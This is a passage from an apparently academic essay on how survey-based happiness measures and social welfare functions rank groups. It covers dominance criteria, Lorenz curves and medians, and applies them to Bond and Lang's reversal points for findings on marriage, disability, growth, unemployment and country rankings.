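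Adler and Decancq follow this order, first assigning a number to each combination of a person's circumstances and preferences and then applying a social welfare function. One of their two main methods uses people's rankings of lotteries, so Greaves's objection may apply to it. The other uses only ordinal preferences over things like income and health. Neither uses the intensity of feelings, although their framework can accommodate measures based on subjective well-being.

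The reply succeeds if there is one best independent measure. If two measures are equally plausible and one is a concave function of the other, the same ranking is utilitarian on one measure and prioritarian on the other, and there may be no fact about which it really is.

Adler rejected Kolm–Pollak functions because doubling everyone's well-being number can change the functions' rankings, which seemed to require one correct unit of well-being. Nebel answers that this objection confuses changing the unit of measurement with changing people's well-being. The parameter k has a unit too, so when only the unit changes, converting k along with the well-being levels keeps the ranking the same. If people really become twice as well off, k doesn't change and the ranking can, but this doesn't imply that well-being has one correct unit.

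Nebel concedes that a constant like k makes a theory less simple, and that we may have no independent reason to believe in one. He also assumes that we know which gains are equal. Replacing h with −exp(−kh) changes which gains are equal, so it is more than a change of units, and Broome's question remains open.

### Three ways of measuring one case

Suppose a counselling service has one free place. It could raise Ruth's life satisfaction from 2 to 3, or Carl's from 7 to 9. The manager uses the Kolm–Pollak function with k = 0.2 per point. Ruth's gain then counts as 0.122 and Carl's as 0.081, so the manager gives Ruth the place. Her gain is half as many points as Carl's but counts 1.5 times as much. The manager is a utilitarian if Ruth's well-being would really rise 1.5 times as much as Carl's, and a prioritarian if it would really rise half as much, as the scores suggest.

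One way to find out is introspection. If people who had been through both changes said that going from 7 to 9 felt twice as big as going from 2 to 3, the manager would be giving each unit of Ruth's gain three times the weight of Carl's. But feelings may not come in units at all. Plant doesn't consider this the main problem, and points out that people answer questions about their happiness about as readily as questions about whether they are married. If the numbers seemed arbitrary to them, more of them would probably refuse to answer. This suggests that people find the scale meaningful, but they could do so without a clear idea of what "twice as big" means.

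Another way is to look at choices under risk. Suppose a person can choose between an even chance of ending up at 3 or 7 and an even chance of 2 or 9. Under expected utility theory, they prefer the 3-or-7 gamble exactly when the utility gain from 2 to 3 is greater than the gain from 7 to 9. The manager has to make the same comparison. If people choose the 3-or-7 gamble, and their utilities follow the manager's curve, then measuring well-being by utility makes the manager a utilitarian.

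People might choose a guaranteed outcome over a gamble only because they are cautious, as in Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi. In an example from Broome, a guaranteed hour of thinking about philosophy could be better than an even chance of two hours or none, even if a day is good in proportion to the hours someone spends thinking about philosophy. Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 that using utilities from gambles in welfare judgements would let people's taste for gambling decide how income is distributed. Broome agrees that gambles are weak evidence by themselves, but thinks Harsanyi's theorem makes them stronger evidence, because the same utilities then determine trade-offs both within a life and between people.

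Choices between gambles can also be evidence against the utilitarian interpretation. If people choose the gamble between 2 and 9 for themselves but still want Ruth to get the place, their attitude to risk doesn't explain their choice between Ruth and Carl. They must either be giving her priority or measuring well-being in some other way.

A third method is to count the smallest differences that people can notice. As Plant mentions, the economist Francis Edgeworth claimed in 1881 that sensation has a "just perceivable increment". Suppose Ruth's improvement contains six such increments and Carl's contains five. Ruth's gain is then 1.2 times as large as Carl's, and the manager is giving each unit of her gain 1.25 times the weight of each unit of his. This method involves neither gambles nor ethics, but it works only if every increment is the same amount of well-being. If Carl could tell feelings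 apart twice as finely, his improvement would contain ten increments, and it is hard to believe this alone would make him gain twice as much. It is also unclear what the smallest noticeable change would be in a judgement about one's life as a whole.

Felt intensity seems the most natural standard for happiness surveys, since the questions are about how people feel, but it is also the hardest to check.

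### Counting the same curve twice

The manager gives the place to Ruth whichever description is right. But the difference between the descriptions can change a ranking when researchers combine a scale correction from one study with ethical weights from another.

Suppose well-being equals a person's life-satisfaction answer raised to the power a, and the social welfare function adds up well-being raised to the power b. The combined power is a × b. Suppose also that each step up the scale adds less well-being than the one before, with a = 0.5, and that the public is utilitarian, so b = 1. Researchers ask people to choose between distributions of answers and find that they rank them by the sum of square roots. The researchers publish this as evidence of inequality aversion, although it comes entirely from people's beliefs about the scale. If an analyst then corrects the scale by taking square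 roots and applies the published power of 0.5 to the result, the combined power is 0.25 instead of the correct 0.5.

Group M has two people who both answer 4, and group Q has two who answer 1 and 10. For each group, the table gives the answer that, if both members gave it, would be as good as their actual answers.

| Calculation | Combined power | M | Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the answers | 1 | 4 | 5.50 | Q |
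| Scale correction or published weights | 0.5 | 4 | 4.33 | Q |
| Both | 0.25 | 4 | 3.72 | M |

The public would rank Q higher, but the analyst ranks M higher by using the same curve twice.

The two curves can also cancel out. Suppose instead that steps grow towards the top, so that a = 2, and that the public is prioritarian with b = 0.5. The combined power is 1, so people rank distributions by the plain average of the answers and appear to have no inequality aversion. They prefer two people at 6 to group Q, by 6 to 5.5. An analyst who squares the answers to correct the scale, but adds no priority for the worse off because people appeared to have none, gets 36 for the two people at 6 and 50.5 for Q. This reverses the public's ranking because the calculation leaves out the priority they do give to the worse off.

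To avoid correcting for unequal steps between points on the well-being scale twice, or not at all, researchers need to know which scale the weights were meant for. If participants in the study that produced the weights allowed for unequal steps, the weights already include that correction, and an analyst should apply them to the original answers. If participants treated every point as the same amount of well-being, the weights reflect only ethical judgments, and the analyst should correct for any unequal steps before applying them. Layard and Oparina, for example, assume equal steps in their curve, so anyone applying it to rescaled answers should first check whether the participants also assumed equal steps.

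## Rankings that hold for many social welfare functions at once

Some rankings are the same under a whole class of social welfare functions. A researcher who finds one doesn't have to decide how much priority to give the worse off and, in the best case, doesn't need to know how far apart the steps on the well-being scale are. Economists look for such rankings with dominance criteria, which compare entire distributions instead of averages.

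### First-order dominance

Let F_A(x) be the share of group A whose well-being is x or less. A first-order dominates B if F_A(x) ≤ F_B(x) for every x. Equivalently, the person at each percentile of A's well-being distribution is at least as well off as the person at the same percentile of B's.

Every function that averages an increasing g of people's well-being then ranks A at least as high. To see why, let well-being take the levels x₁, x₂ and so on, from lowest to highest. The average of g in A minus the average in B is

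Σ [g(x_{h+1}) − g(x_h)] × [F_B(x_h) − F_A(x_h)].

This is the formula for renumbering answer categories, with g in place of the scores. Neither bracket can be negative, so the sum can't be either.

Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2021), in *Ranking distributions of an ordinal variable*, also prove the converse, that all these functions rank A above B only if A dominates B. If A had a larger share than B at or below some level, someone who cared only about the share of people above that level would rank B higher.

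Stretching or squeezing the scale only replaces one increasing function with another, so it can't overturn first-order dominance. But often neither distribution dominates the other. Town X (4, 6, 8) and town Y (5, 5, 7) can't be ranked this way, because X has both the worst-off and the best-off resident.

### Second-order dominance and generalized Lorenz curves

We can rank more pairs if we consider only functions that are concave as well as increasing, which include the utilitarian function and all prioritarian ones. These functions all rank A at least as high as B if A second-order dominates B, meaning that for every level z, the area under A's cumulative curve up to z is no larger than the area under B's. This area is the group's average shortfall below z, counting people above z as having no shortfall. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* applies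 the same idea to incomes, where one distribution second-order dominates another if its poverty gap is no larger than the other's at any poverty line.

The economist Anthony Shorrocks gave an equivalent test in 1983 that is easier to draw. Take the worst-off i people in a group of n, add up their well-being and divide by n:

GL(i/n) = (w₁ + … + wᵢ)/n.

Plotting this for every i gives the generalized Lorenz curve, which starts at zero and ends at the group's average. Group A second-order dominates group B if A's curve is nowhere below B's. Suppose group C has well-being of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and group D has 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9.

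| Worst-off people included | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Group D | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

C's curve is higher throughout, so C second-order dominates D. It doesn't first-order dominate D, whose best-off member has 9 instead of 8.

The proof for groups of equal size compares people in the same position. Let wᵢ and vᵢ be the well-being of the person in position i in C and D, counting from the worst-off. Let cᵢ be the slope of the straight line joining the points on g at vᵢ and wᵢ, so that g(wᵢ) − g(vᵢ) = cᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ). (If the two levels are equal, use the slope of g there.) The slopes are positive because g is increasing, and they never rise from one position to the next because g is concave. Let Sᵢ be C's lead over D in total well-being among the worst-off i people. Then

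Σ g(wᵢ) − Σ g(vᵢ) = (c₁ − c₂)S₁ + (c₂ − c₃)S₂ + … + (cₙ₋₁ − cₙ)Sₙ₋₁ + cₙSₙ.

If C's generalized Lorenz curve is nowhere below D's, no Sᵢ is negative, so no term on the right is negative. For a utilitarian, all the slopes are equal, so only the last term remains, which is the difference in total well-being.

The same equation covers rank-weighted functions, with the weights replacing the slopes. Leximin also ranks C higher, because C must be better off at the first position where the groups differ. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) mention that in 1973 Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett extended such results beyond additive functions.

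Ordinary Lorenz curves, which show the share of the total held by the poorest person, the poorest two, and so on, can be misleading about welfare. Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, start with five people who earn 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. If the middle person's income rises to 11, nobody loses, but the share of the poorest two falls from 20% to 19.1% and the Lorenz curves cross. If the richest person loses 2 instead, the Lorenz curve rises although nobody has gained. The generalized Lorenz curve avoids both problems because it uses amounts instead of shares.

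Unlike first-order dominance, second-order dominance depends on the scale. C still dominates D if each step up the scale adds less well-being than the one before, because combining two increasing, concave functions gives another increasing, concave function. But if each step adds more, for example because true well-being is the square of these numbers, D has the larger total, 195 against 190, so C no longer dominates it.

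### The rule for bell curves

If well-being is normally distributed in both groups, group A second-order dominates group B exactly when A's mean is at least as high as B's and its variance is no larger.

These conditions are enough because two steps turn A's distribution into B's, and neither can raise the average of a function that is increasing and concave. The first step reduces everyone's well-being by the difference between the means, which can't raise the average of an increasing function. The second adds to each person's well-being a random amount with a mean of zero and just enough variance to match B's. This can't raise the average of a concave function, because a gamble with a mean of zero never adds value on such a curve.

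Both conditions are also necessary. The Kolm–Pollak equivalent of a normal distribution is μ − kσ²/2, so the group with the higher mean ranks first when k is close to zero, and the group with the smaller variance ranks first when k is very large. If A has the lower mean or the larger variance, B therefore ranks first for some value of k.

The fitted curves for Moving to Opportunity pass this test, with the movers ahead. They don't satisfy first-order dominance, which also requires equal variances, so Bond and Lang can reverse the order of the averages by stretching the top of the scale.

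### Dominance in the answers and in latent well-being

If one group's survey answers first-order dominate another's, no renumbering of the answers that keeps their order can reverse the ranking of the groups' average scores. A prioritarian who applies an increasing concave function to the scores will agree with the ranking. But people who gave the same answer get the same score even if their well-being differs, so dominance in the answers doesn't establish dominance in latent well-being.

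Kaplan and Zhao (2023), in *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data*, work out what survey answers show about latent well-being when its distribution is unknown. Their method compares people at the same percentile. In Ashby, 10% of residents are "not too happy" and 80% are "pretty happy" or worse. In Barton, the figures are 20% and 65%. Suppose that everyone has the same cut-offs between answers. At every percentile between the 10th and the 20th, the person in Ashby is then "pretty happy" and the person in Barton is "not too happy", so Ashby does better there on any scale. Barton does better between the 65th and the 80th. At the remaining percentiles, the two people give the same answer, so either could be better off.

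If the cumulative distributions of two groups' answers cross, as they do here, neither group can dominate the other in latent well-being, provided both groups use the same cut-offs. If the distributions don't cross, latent dominance is possible but unproven.

The assumption of equal cut-offs can be weakened. If the group that seems worse off has lower cut-offs, its members call themselves happy more readily, so their answers look better than they would with equal cut-offs. Wherever the group still does worse at some percentile, the deficit is real. Kaplan and Zhao mention a study of health in which older adults were somewhat more inclined than younger ones with similar limitations to report good health. The answers would then understate how much healthier the young are. If the group that seems worse off has higher cut-offs instead, its apparent disadvantage could be entirely due to the way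 its members answer.

### Hammond transfers

The Pigou–Dalton principle requires one person to gain exactly as much as another loses, but comparing the sizes of gains and losses has no meaning on an ordinal scale. Gravel and colleagues replace the principle with an idea Peter Hammond proposed in 1976. In a Hammond transfer, a worse-off person moves up by any number of categories and a better-off person moves down by any number, as long as the loser doesn't end up below the gainer. On a scale from 0 to 10, moving one person from 2 to 3 and another from 9 to 4 counts as an improvement.

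An additive function approves all such transfers only if it gives very heavy weight to the bottom of the scale. Gravel and colleagues show that moving up one category must count for at least as much as moving from there to the top, so moving from 0 to 1 must count for at least as much as moving from 1 to 10. A Kolm–Pollak function applied to the answers satisfies this only if k is at least 0.69 per point, while the manager of the counselling service used 0.2.

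The test for whether all these functions agree computes a running figure for each distribution. The figure starts as the share of people in the lowest category. At each later category, the test doubles the figure and adds that category's share. A "H-dominates" B if A's figure is never higher than B's below the top category. This happens exactly when Hammond transfers and upward moves alone could turn B's distribution into A's.

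Gravel and colleagues applied the test to ladder answers from the 2014 Gallup World Poll for 29 large countries, which form 406 pairs. First-order dominance ranks 148 pairs, or 36%. Mexico dominates 25 of the other 28 countries. H-dominance ranks 329 pairs, or 81%.

Some of the additional rankings are hard to accept. Bangladesh H-dominates Germany, although its average is 5.82 and Germany's is 6.55, and 44% of Bangladeshis answered 5 or lower compared with 26% of Germans. This happens because about 1% of Germans answered 0 and practically no Bangladeshis did. With 1,000 to 1,500 respondents per country, the ranking depends on 10 to 15 Germans. Gravel and colleagues show that H-dominance approaches leximin as the categories become finer, and with eleven categories it is already close. On a three-category scale it is much less extreme, since it requires only that moving from the bottom category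 to the middle one count for at least as much as moving from the middle to the top.

### Median-preserving spreads

Other ordinal criteria rank groups by inequality alone. Allison and Foster proposed the best known of these in 2004. When two groups have the same median answer, the first is more unequal if moving people in the second away from the median would produce the first group's distribution. By this criterion, Barton is more unequal than Ashby because the median answer in both villages is "pretty happy" and Barton has more people both above and below it.

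Kaplan and Zhao show that this also implies a larger gap in latent well-being between the 15th and 70th percentiles in Barton than in Ashby. In Ashby, the people at both percentiles are "pretty happy", so the gap is smaller than the width of that category. In Barton, the person at the 15th percentile is "not too happy" and the person at the 70th is "very happy", so the gap is larger than that width. This is still true if Barton's cut-offs are both higher or both lower than Ashby's by the same amount. The argument requires the cumulative shares to cross, but the medians don't have to be equal.

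A greater spread doesn't necessarily make a group worse off overall. Allison and Foster's criterion doesn't determine whether Barton's additional "very happy" people make up for its additional "not too happy" ones.

The median-preserving spread criterion also applies to few pairs. In *Inequality Comparisons with Ordinal Data*, Jenkins (2019) compared life satisfaction in six countries, using answers from 1 to 10 in the World Values Survey. Only one of the 15 pairs, New Zealand and Canada, showed a median-preserving spread. Eight pairs showed first-order dominance, which rules out such a spread. The criterion also requires equal medians, so it could not rank South Africa, whose median was 7, against the other countries, whose median was 8.

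Jenkins proposes a test based on a different idea of inequality, from Cowell and Flachaire. It gives each person a status equal to the share of the population at or below their answer, and compares generalized Lorenz curves of status. It ranks 8 of the 15 pairs of countries, with South Africa more unequal than each of the other five. For Allison and Foster, inequality is greatest when half the population gives the lowest answer and half the highest. But Jenkins's index is higher for a population spread evenly over ten answers (0.615) than for that one (0.375), which would probably seem odd to someone worried about a divided society.

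### Comparing medians

Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile*, suggest that researchers respond to Bond and Lang by comparing medians instead of means. If τ is any increasing transformation of latent well-being H, then

median of τ(H) = τ(median of H).

If the median person in group A is happier than the median person in group B, no increasing transformation of the happiness scale can reverse this ranking. The transformation changes the median person's number, but not who the median person is. A comparison of averages can be reversed because an average depends on the size of everyone's number.

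Chen and colleagues estimate medians in two ways, both assuming that the groups share the same cut-offs. The simpler method is ordered probit with a separate spread for each group. It assumes a bell curve, whose median equals its mean, so existing estimates of the mean also serve as estimates of the median. Bond and Lang's estimates of this kind, before they stretched the scale, had the same direction as the original studies' results in all nine cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that the nine findings hold if they are read as statements about medians.

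The other method drops the bell curve and assumes that unobserved influences on happiness have a median of zero whatever a person's observed characteristics, and that higher income raises median happiness. Chen and colleagues used it to examine the Easterlin paradox, in which richer people are happier than poorer people at any given time but a country's people don't become happier as it grows richer. In a sample of 9,500 GSS answers from 1974 to 2006, median happiness did not rise with GDP per person. The finding that richer people are happier came from the ordered probit and logit models, because the more flexible method assumes it. The methods gave broadly similar estimates for age, education, sex and marriage. Marriage, for example, raised median happiness as much as an income increase of 4.3 standard deviations in the probit model and 5.5 in the flexible one.

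These medians still depend on assumptions about people who give the same answer. The middle person in both Ashby and Barton is "pretty happy". That person ranks 57% of the way up among the "pretty happy" residents in Ashby and 67% in Barton, but the answers don't show which of the two is happier. If happiness in each town follows a bell curve, Barton's median is higher, at 0.69 to Ashby's 0.60. Stretching the scale cannot reverse this ranking, but assuming distributions with another shape could.

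The assumption that groups share the same cut-offs matters just as much. Oparina and Srisuma (2019), in *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification*, estimated that women in a large British survey overstated their life satisfaction relative to men. If so, comparing medians would be as misleading as comparing averages.

Even when the medians are correct, they may be a poor guide to which group is better off. Consider two groups of five people.

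| | Group K | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 0, 0, 6, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 9, 9 |
| Median | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Lowest | 0 | 5 |

The median ranks K first, but L is at least three points higher in every position except the middle, where it is one point lower. L second-order dominates K, so every utilitarian and prioritarian function ranks L first, as does leximin. A government that maximised the median would reduce two people from 5 to 0, and two others from 9 to 6, to raise the middle person from 5 to 6.

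The ranking by medians doesn't depend on the size of the steps because it uses only the level of the person in the middle. The median is a sensible description of a typical person, but it is an unusual social welfare function that few people would defend as a guide to policy. Under the conditions that Roberts discusses, any rule that uses only comparisons of levels must depend on a single position in the distribution, and choosing the middle position is an ethical decision.

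Researchers could instead compare a percentile below the median, since rankings by any percentile stay the same when the scale changes. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, the later, 2022 version of Chen and colleagues' paper, reports that the factors affecting median happiness also affect the lower and upper quartiles. For some questions, the bottom of the distribution matters most. Kaplan and Zhao compared the mental health of American men in 2006 and 2008, before and during the Great Recession, on a scale from 1 to 25. The median always indicated good mental health, so it revealed little. Comparing the whole distributions gave evidence that men in poverty had worse mental health during the recession.

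If A does at least as well as B at every percentile, A first-order dominates B. The more percentiles a researcher reports, the less the result depends on which position in the distribution matters most, but the more likely it is that A will be ahead at some percentiles and B at others.

### Pairs without a ranking

Robust criteria leave many pairs unranked. In the Gallup data, first-order dominance does not rank 258 of the 406 pairs of countries. Comparing medians also leaves 111 pairs tied, because the median answers for the 29 countries take only five different values.

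Two towns can be unranked without being equally good. Second-order dominance does not rank X and Y, but a utilitarian prefers one town and a strongly prioritarian observer prefers the other. If everyone in X rose by a tenth of a point, both observers would judge X better than before, but the pair would still be unranked.

Sampling error adds to the difficulty, since a few answers at the bottom of the scale can make two curves cross. In *Bayesian Inference for Multidimensional Welfare Comparisons*, Gunawan, Griffiths and Chotikapanich (2024) deal with this by estimating the probabilities that one distribution dominates the other, that the reverse is true, and that neither dominates. These probabilities are more informative than a test's failure to reject dominance, which may only mean that the sample was small. The paper applies the method to Australian data on income, mental health, education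 and happiness.

### Restricting the range of inequality aversion

A middle course is to consider only the social welfare functions that someone might reasonably hold. For instance, Ashby ranks above Barton if moving from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is worth more than 1.5 times as much as moving from "pretty happy" to "very happy". The table shows what follows if people agree on a range for this ratio.

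| Ratios allowed | Higher |
|---|---|
| Any positive number (first-order dominance) | Unranked |
| 1 or more (concave functions) | Unranked |
| 1 to 1.4 | Barton |
| 2 to 4 | Ashby |

The ratio reflects both the size of the steps and any extra weight for the worse off, so people can have different reasons for agreeing that it is between 2 and 4. In the table, people who give the same answer count as equally well off.

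For normal distributions, a researcher needs to check only the lowest and highest values of k in the range, because the difference between two groups' equivalents is linear in k. In Bond and Lang's example with means of 0.50 and 0.60, the order reverses at a k of about 1.75. Anyone with inequality aversion between 0 and 1 will therefore rank the group with the higher mean first, although neither group second-order dominates the other. With other distributions, the order can reverse more than once, so it is safer to check the whole range.

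Restricting the shape of g can also settle some rankings when generalized Lorenz curves cross. In another example from Bellù and Liberati, a policy changes incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 to 4, 6, 8, 11 and 16. It moves one unit from the middle person to the lowest and one from the fourth person to the highest. The curves cross, so some concave functions rank the new distribution higher and others rank it lower. But if we treat these incomes as levels of well-being, every Atkinson and Kolm–Pollak function with positive inequality aversion ranks the new distribution higher. In both families, the weight on a gain falls fastest near the bottom, so the equalising transfer at the bottom raises social welfare more than the transfer at the top lowers it.

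Restricting the set of functions produces more rankings, but each ranking is only as convincing as the reasons for the restriction. A researcher who chooses the range after seeing the data could obtain almost any result for a close pair. Publishing the point at which the ranking reverses, such as an α of 2.08 for towns X and Y, lets readers who would have chosen a different range see which town they should rank first.

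## How well-known happiness findings fare under different social welfare functions

Bond and Lang's reversal points show how easily a finding about happiness can change, and which end of the well-being scale it depends on. Some findings hold no matter how much weight the unhappy get, and only extra weight on the happy can reverse them. Others depend on how much priority the worse off get.

As before, a negative c stretches the bottom of the scale, like a Kolm–Pollak function with k = −c, and a positive c stretches the top.

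Values of c from different surveys aren't directly comparable, because each survey's unit of well-being is the width of its second-lowest answer category. The standard deviation of well-being is about 0.6 units in the American GSS, which has three categories, and about 2.5 in a British survey with seven. A c of −0.7 is therefore a mild stretch in the GSS but a strong one in the British survey.

A better figure for comparing surveys is e^(kσ), where σ is the standard deviation. This is the weight on a small gain for one person divided by the weight on the same gain for someone one standard deviation better off. The ratio is about 3.6 when the stretched distribution is as skewed as American incomes, and about 5.4 when it is as skewed as American wealth.

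### Marriage, children and disability

The British Household Panel Survey interviewed the same people every year and asked how satisfied they were with their life overall, on a scale from 1 to 7. Bond and Lang used the answers that people aged 16 to 60 gave from 1996 to 2008 and fitted a bell curve to each group. The table lists the group with the higher mean first.

| Groups compared | Means | Variances | Reversal point (c) |
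|---|---|---|---|
| Men: married, never married | 5.395, 5.264 | 4.970, 5.788 | 0.32 |
| Women: married, never married | 5.807, 5.427 | 6.411, 6.129 | −2.69 |
| Married men: without children, with children | 5.774, 5.501 | 6.081, 5.347 | −0.74 |
| Married women: without children, with children | 5.944, 5.685 | 6.853, 6.048 | −0.64 |
| Years without disability, with disability | 4.409, 3.453 | 5.288, 6.646 | 1.41 |

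For men and marriage, the reversal point is c = 2 × (5.395 − 5.264)/(5.788 − 4.970) = 0.32. Married men have the higher mean and the narrower spread, so single men can come first only if the top of the scale is stretched. A small stretch is enough, since at c = 0.32 single men's well-being would still be less skewed than American incomes, whose skewness it would match at c = 0.54.

Married women have a higher mean than single women but a slightly wider spread, so a social welfare function could rank single women first only if it gave extreme priority to the worse off. At c = −2.69, a gain for one woman counts more than 800 times as much as the same gain for a woman one standard deviation better off. The average for married women on that scale falls within the lowest 0.1% of their distribution, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the most miserable women in each group.

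These figures compare married people with people who have never married, leaving out anyone widowed, separated or divorced. They don't show that marriage makes people happier. Bond and Lang mention research in which people became happier when they married and then returned to their earlier level.

The comparisons involving children are more sensitive to inequality aversion. Parents who live with their children have lower average life satisfaction than other married people, but their answers imply that fewer of them are very unhappy and fewer are very happy. Someone with k above 0.74 would rank fathers ahead of childless husbands, and someone with k above 0.64 would rank mothers ahead of childless wives. At these thresholds, a person counts five or six times as much as someone one standard deviation better off, which is about the same skew as in American wealth.

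Bond and Lang followed people who became disabled during the survey, and compared the years when they reported a disability with the years when they didn't. Until 2003 the survey asked whether people were registered as disabled, and from 2004 whether they considered themselves disabled. Happiness has a much lower mean and a wider spread in the years with a disability. To reverse the ranking, the top of the happiness scale would have to be stretched more than twice as strongly as it would to match the distribution of American wealth. Bond and Lang themselves find it easy to believe that disabled people are less happy on average.

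The best-known claim about disability is that people adapt to it, sometimes almost completely. The comparison doesn't test this directly, because the survey had too few people with long-term disabilities to follow their recovery. But the means differ by about 0.4 standard deviations, which suggests that any adaptation is incomplete.

### Growth and women's happiness in the United States

The United States is often the leading example of the Easterlin paradox, the claim that people don't become happier as their country grows richer. Between 1973 and 2006, its GDP per person nearly doubled, while average happiness in the General Social Survey (GSS) fell slightly.

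Bond and Lang found that the spread of happiness also narrowed as income grew. Someone who gives enough weight to unhappy people can therefore conclude that growth coincided with rising well-being. The reversal point is c = −0.68, where a gain for one person counts about 1.5 times as much as the same gain for someone one standard deviation better off. Among the findings for which Bond and Lang give a negative reversal point, this one requires the least priority for the worse off to reverse.

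A reversed sign is weak evidence if the new effect is close to zero. Bond and Lang's estimate of the effect of income becomes significantly positive at the 5% level only at c = −2.25, where happiness is slightly more skewed than income. Kaiser and Vendrik repeated the calculation with standard errors that allow for correlation between one year and the next, and found that the effect became significant only at c = −4.34. At that value, a person one standard deviation worse off would count about 14 times as much.

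Kaiser and Vendrik also examined the effect of changing only the scores assigned to the three answers. Their estimates imply that when GDP per person doubles, the share of people who are "very happy" falls by 3.7 percentage points and the share who are "not too happy" falls by 1.8. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the first change outweighs the second, so the average falls. If the top score is 2.47 instead of 3, the two changes cancel out and income has no effect on the average. That scoring makes the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

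A larger ratio makes the effect positive, but no ratio makes it statistically significant. In the most extreme case, the scores approach 1, 2 and 2, so only the share of "not too happy" people matters, and the p-value is still 0.13. Kaiser and Vendrik conclude that the Easterlin paradox cannot be rejected for the United States, however the answers are numbered.

The fall in happiness isn't significant with equally spaced scores either. It becomes significant only if the gap between the top two scores is much wider than the gap between the bottom two, with scores of about 1, 2 and 5.43. The most reasonable reading is that the answers show no clear change in either direction, which is consistent with the paradox that happiness hasn't risen. Chen and colleagues' result for the median also supports this reading.

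The result also depends on whether the regression includes a time trend. When Kaiser and Vendrik added a steady one, higher income went with higher average happiness, and no renumbering could reverse this. They think the association may reflect booms and recessions instead of long-run growth, so it is weak evidence about the paradox.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that American women became less happy relative to men between 1972 and 2006, despite large social and economic gains. Bond and Lang reproduced the decline assuming happiness follows a bell curve, but found that women's happiness had also become less spread out relative to men's. The trend is no longer statistically significant at c = −0.35, where someone one standard deviation worse off gets only about a quarter more weight. It doesn't reverse until c = −4.7.

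It takes very little inequality aversion to make the relative decline uncertain, but a great deal to turn it into a relative improvement. Bond and Lang kept c constant over the whole period, but they note that the estimated decline would be smaller if the distribution of well-being became more skewed over time, as income and wealth did.

### Unemployment, inflation and income

The misery index, a political slogan sometimes used to measure economic hardship, adds the unemployment rate to the inflation rate, so it counts a percentage point of each as equally bad. In 2001, Rafael Di Tella, Robert MacCulloch and Andrew Oswald used life-satisfaction data to estimate that a point of unemployment is about 1.7 times as bad as a point of inflation. Bond and Lang's ratio of 1.73, which assumes that happiness follows a bell curve, comes from somewhat later data.

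In those data, higher unemployment lowers average life satisfaction and widens its spread, while inflation lowers the average without a clear effect on the spread. Giving extra weight to the worse off therefore makes unemployment look worse relative to inflation. The ratio rises to 2.06 at c = −0.375 and then hardly changes, at 2.10 for c = −1.075 and 2.07 for c = −1.4. Anyone who gives the worse off substantial priority will therefore conclude that unemployment is about twice as bad as inflation, almost regardless of how much priority they give.

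Stretching the top of the scale has a larger effect. The misery index, which weights unemployment and inflation equally, is correct at c = 0.375, where the ratio is 1.00. At c = 1.075, when life satisfaction is about as skewed as income, higher unemployment appears to raise average well-being, although neither its effect nor that of inflation is statistically significant. This could happen if people in secure jobs compare themselves with the unemployed and feel better off. Accepting this as an ethical view would require caring much more about people in secure jobs than about people who lost theirs.

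The estimated effect of inflation under the bell curve is only about twice its standard error, so the ratio of 1.73 is very uncertain even without any change to the scale.

Ratios involving income, which researchers use to express other effects in money, vary more. Kaiser and Vendrik used German survey data from 1984 to 2015 to calculate how much extra household income would compensate someone with the average household income for being unemployed or disabled. The original answers run from 0 to 10.

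| Scale | Unemployment | Disability |
|---|---|---|
| Each step 1.5 times the one before (c = 0.4) | €92,782 | €21,968 |
| Equal steps (c = 0) | €146,050 | €34,677 |
| Each step two-thirds of the one before (c = −0.4) | €273,885 | €53,100 |

The compensation for unemployment in the last row is nearly twice as high as with equal steps, whether that row reflects a view about the scale or priority for the worse off. These amounts are very large because the estimated effect of income is small compared with that of unemployment.

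*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* recalculated the ratio between the effects of unemployment and household income in nine published studies. The ratio ranged from slightly above zero to −18.25, depending on the study and the numbers assigned to the answers. The direction of the two effects was much more stable. The choice of scale or weights hardly matters for judging whether unemployment is harmful, but it matters a lot for deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

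### Happiness over the life cycle

Many studies find that happiness is U-shaped over adult life, falling towards middle age and then recovering. Bond and Lang examined this using life-satisfaction answers from men in twelve European countries, whom they grouped into five-year age bands. If satisfaction is assumed to be normally distributed, most countries show roughly a U, but satisfaction rises with age in West Germany and Luxembourg and falls in Portugal.

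They then stretched each end of the scale until life satisfaction was as skewed as American wealth. Stretching the bottom turns the U-shapes in Italy and the Netherlands into steady declines, and the rise in West Germany into a hump that peaks in middle age. In Denmark, satisfaction falls throughout adult life if the bottom is stretched and rises throughout if the top is. Stretching the bottom deepens the British U, while stretching the top brings it closer to a hump.

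Some of these changes arise because life satisfaction varies more among older men than among younger ones in Denmark, the Netherlands and West Germany. Giving priority to the worse off therefore counts against the older age groups, even where their average satisfaction is high. In Spain, France, Ireland and Portugal, the shape differs from country to country but is about the same on all three scales.

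The U-shape therefore does not hold under every social welfare function. In several countries, whether older men are better off than middle-aged men depends on how much weight goes to the unhappiest older men. Objective data give some independent support for a low point in middle age. Bond and Lang mention that antidepressant use in 27 European countries peaks in mid-life, and that admissions to psychiatric hospitals rise and then fall with age. But these figures describe people with serious problems, and can't show how the average person's well-being changes.

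### Ranking 59 countries

The World Values Survey of 2010–2014 asked people whether they were very happy, rather happy, not very happy or not at all happy. Bond and Lang used the answers to rank 59 countries by average happiness five times, once assuming that happiness follows a bell curve and four times after stretching that scale. The two strongest stretches, at c = 1.72 and c = −1.72, make happiness in the average country as skewed as American wealth.

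| Country | c = 1.72 | c = 0.5 | Bell curve | c = −0.5 | c = −1.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Uzbekistan | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nigeria | 1 | 2 | 5 | 18 | 59 |
| Ghana | 2 | 3 | 7 | 17 | 57 |
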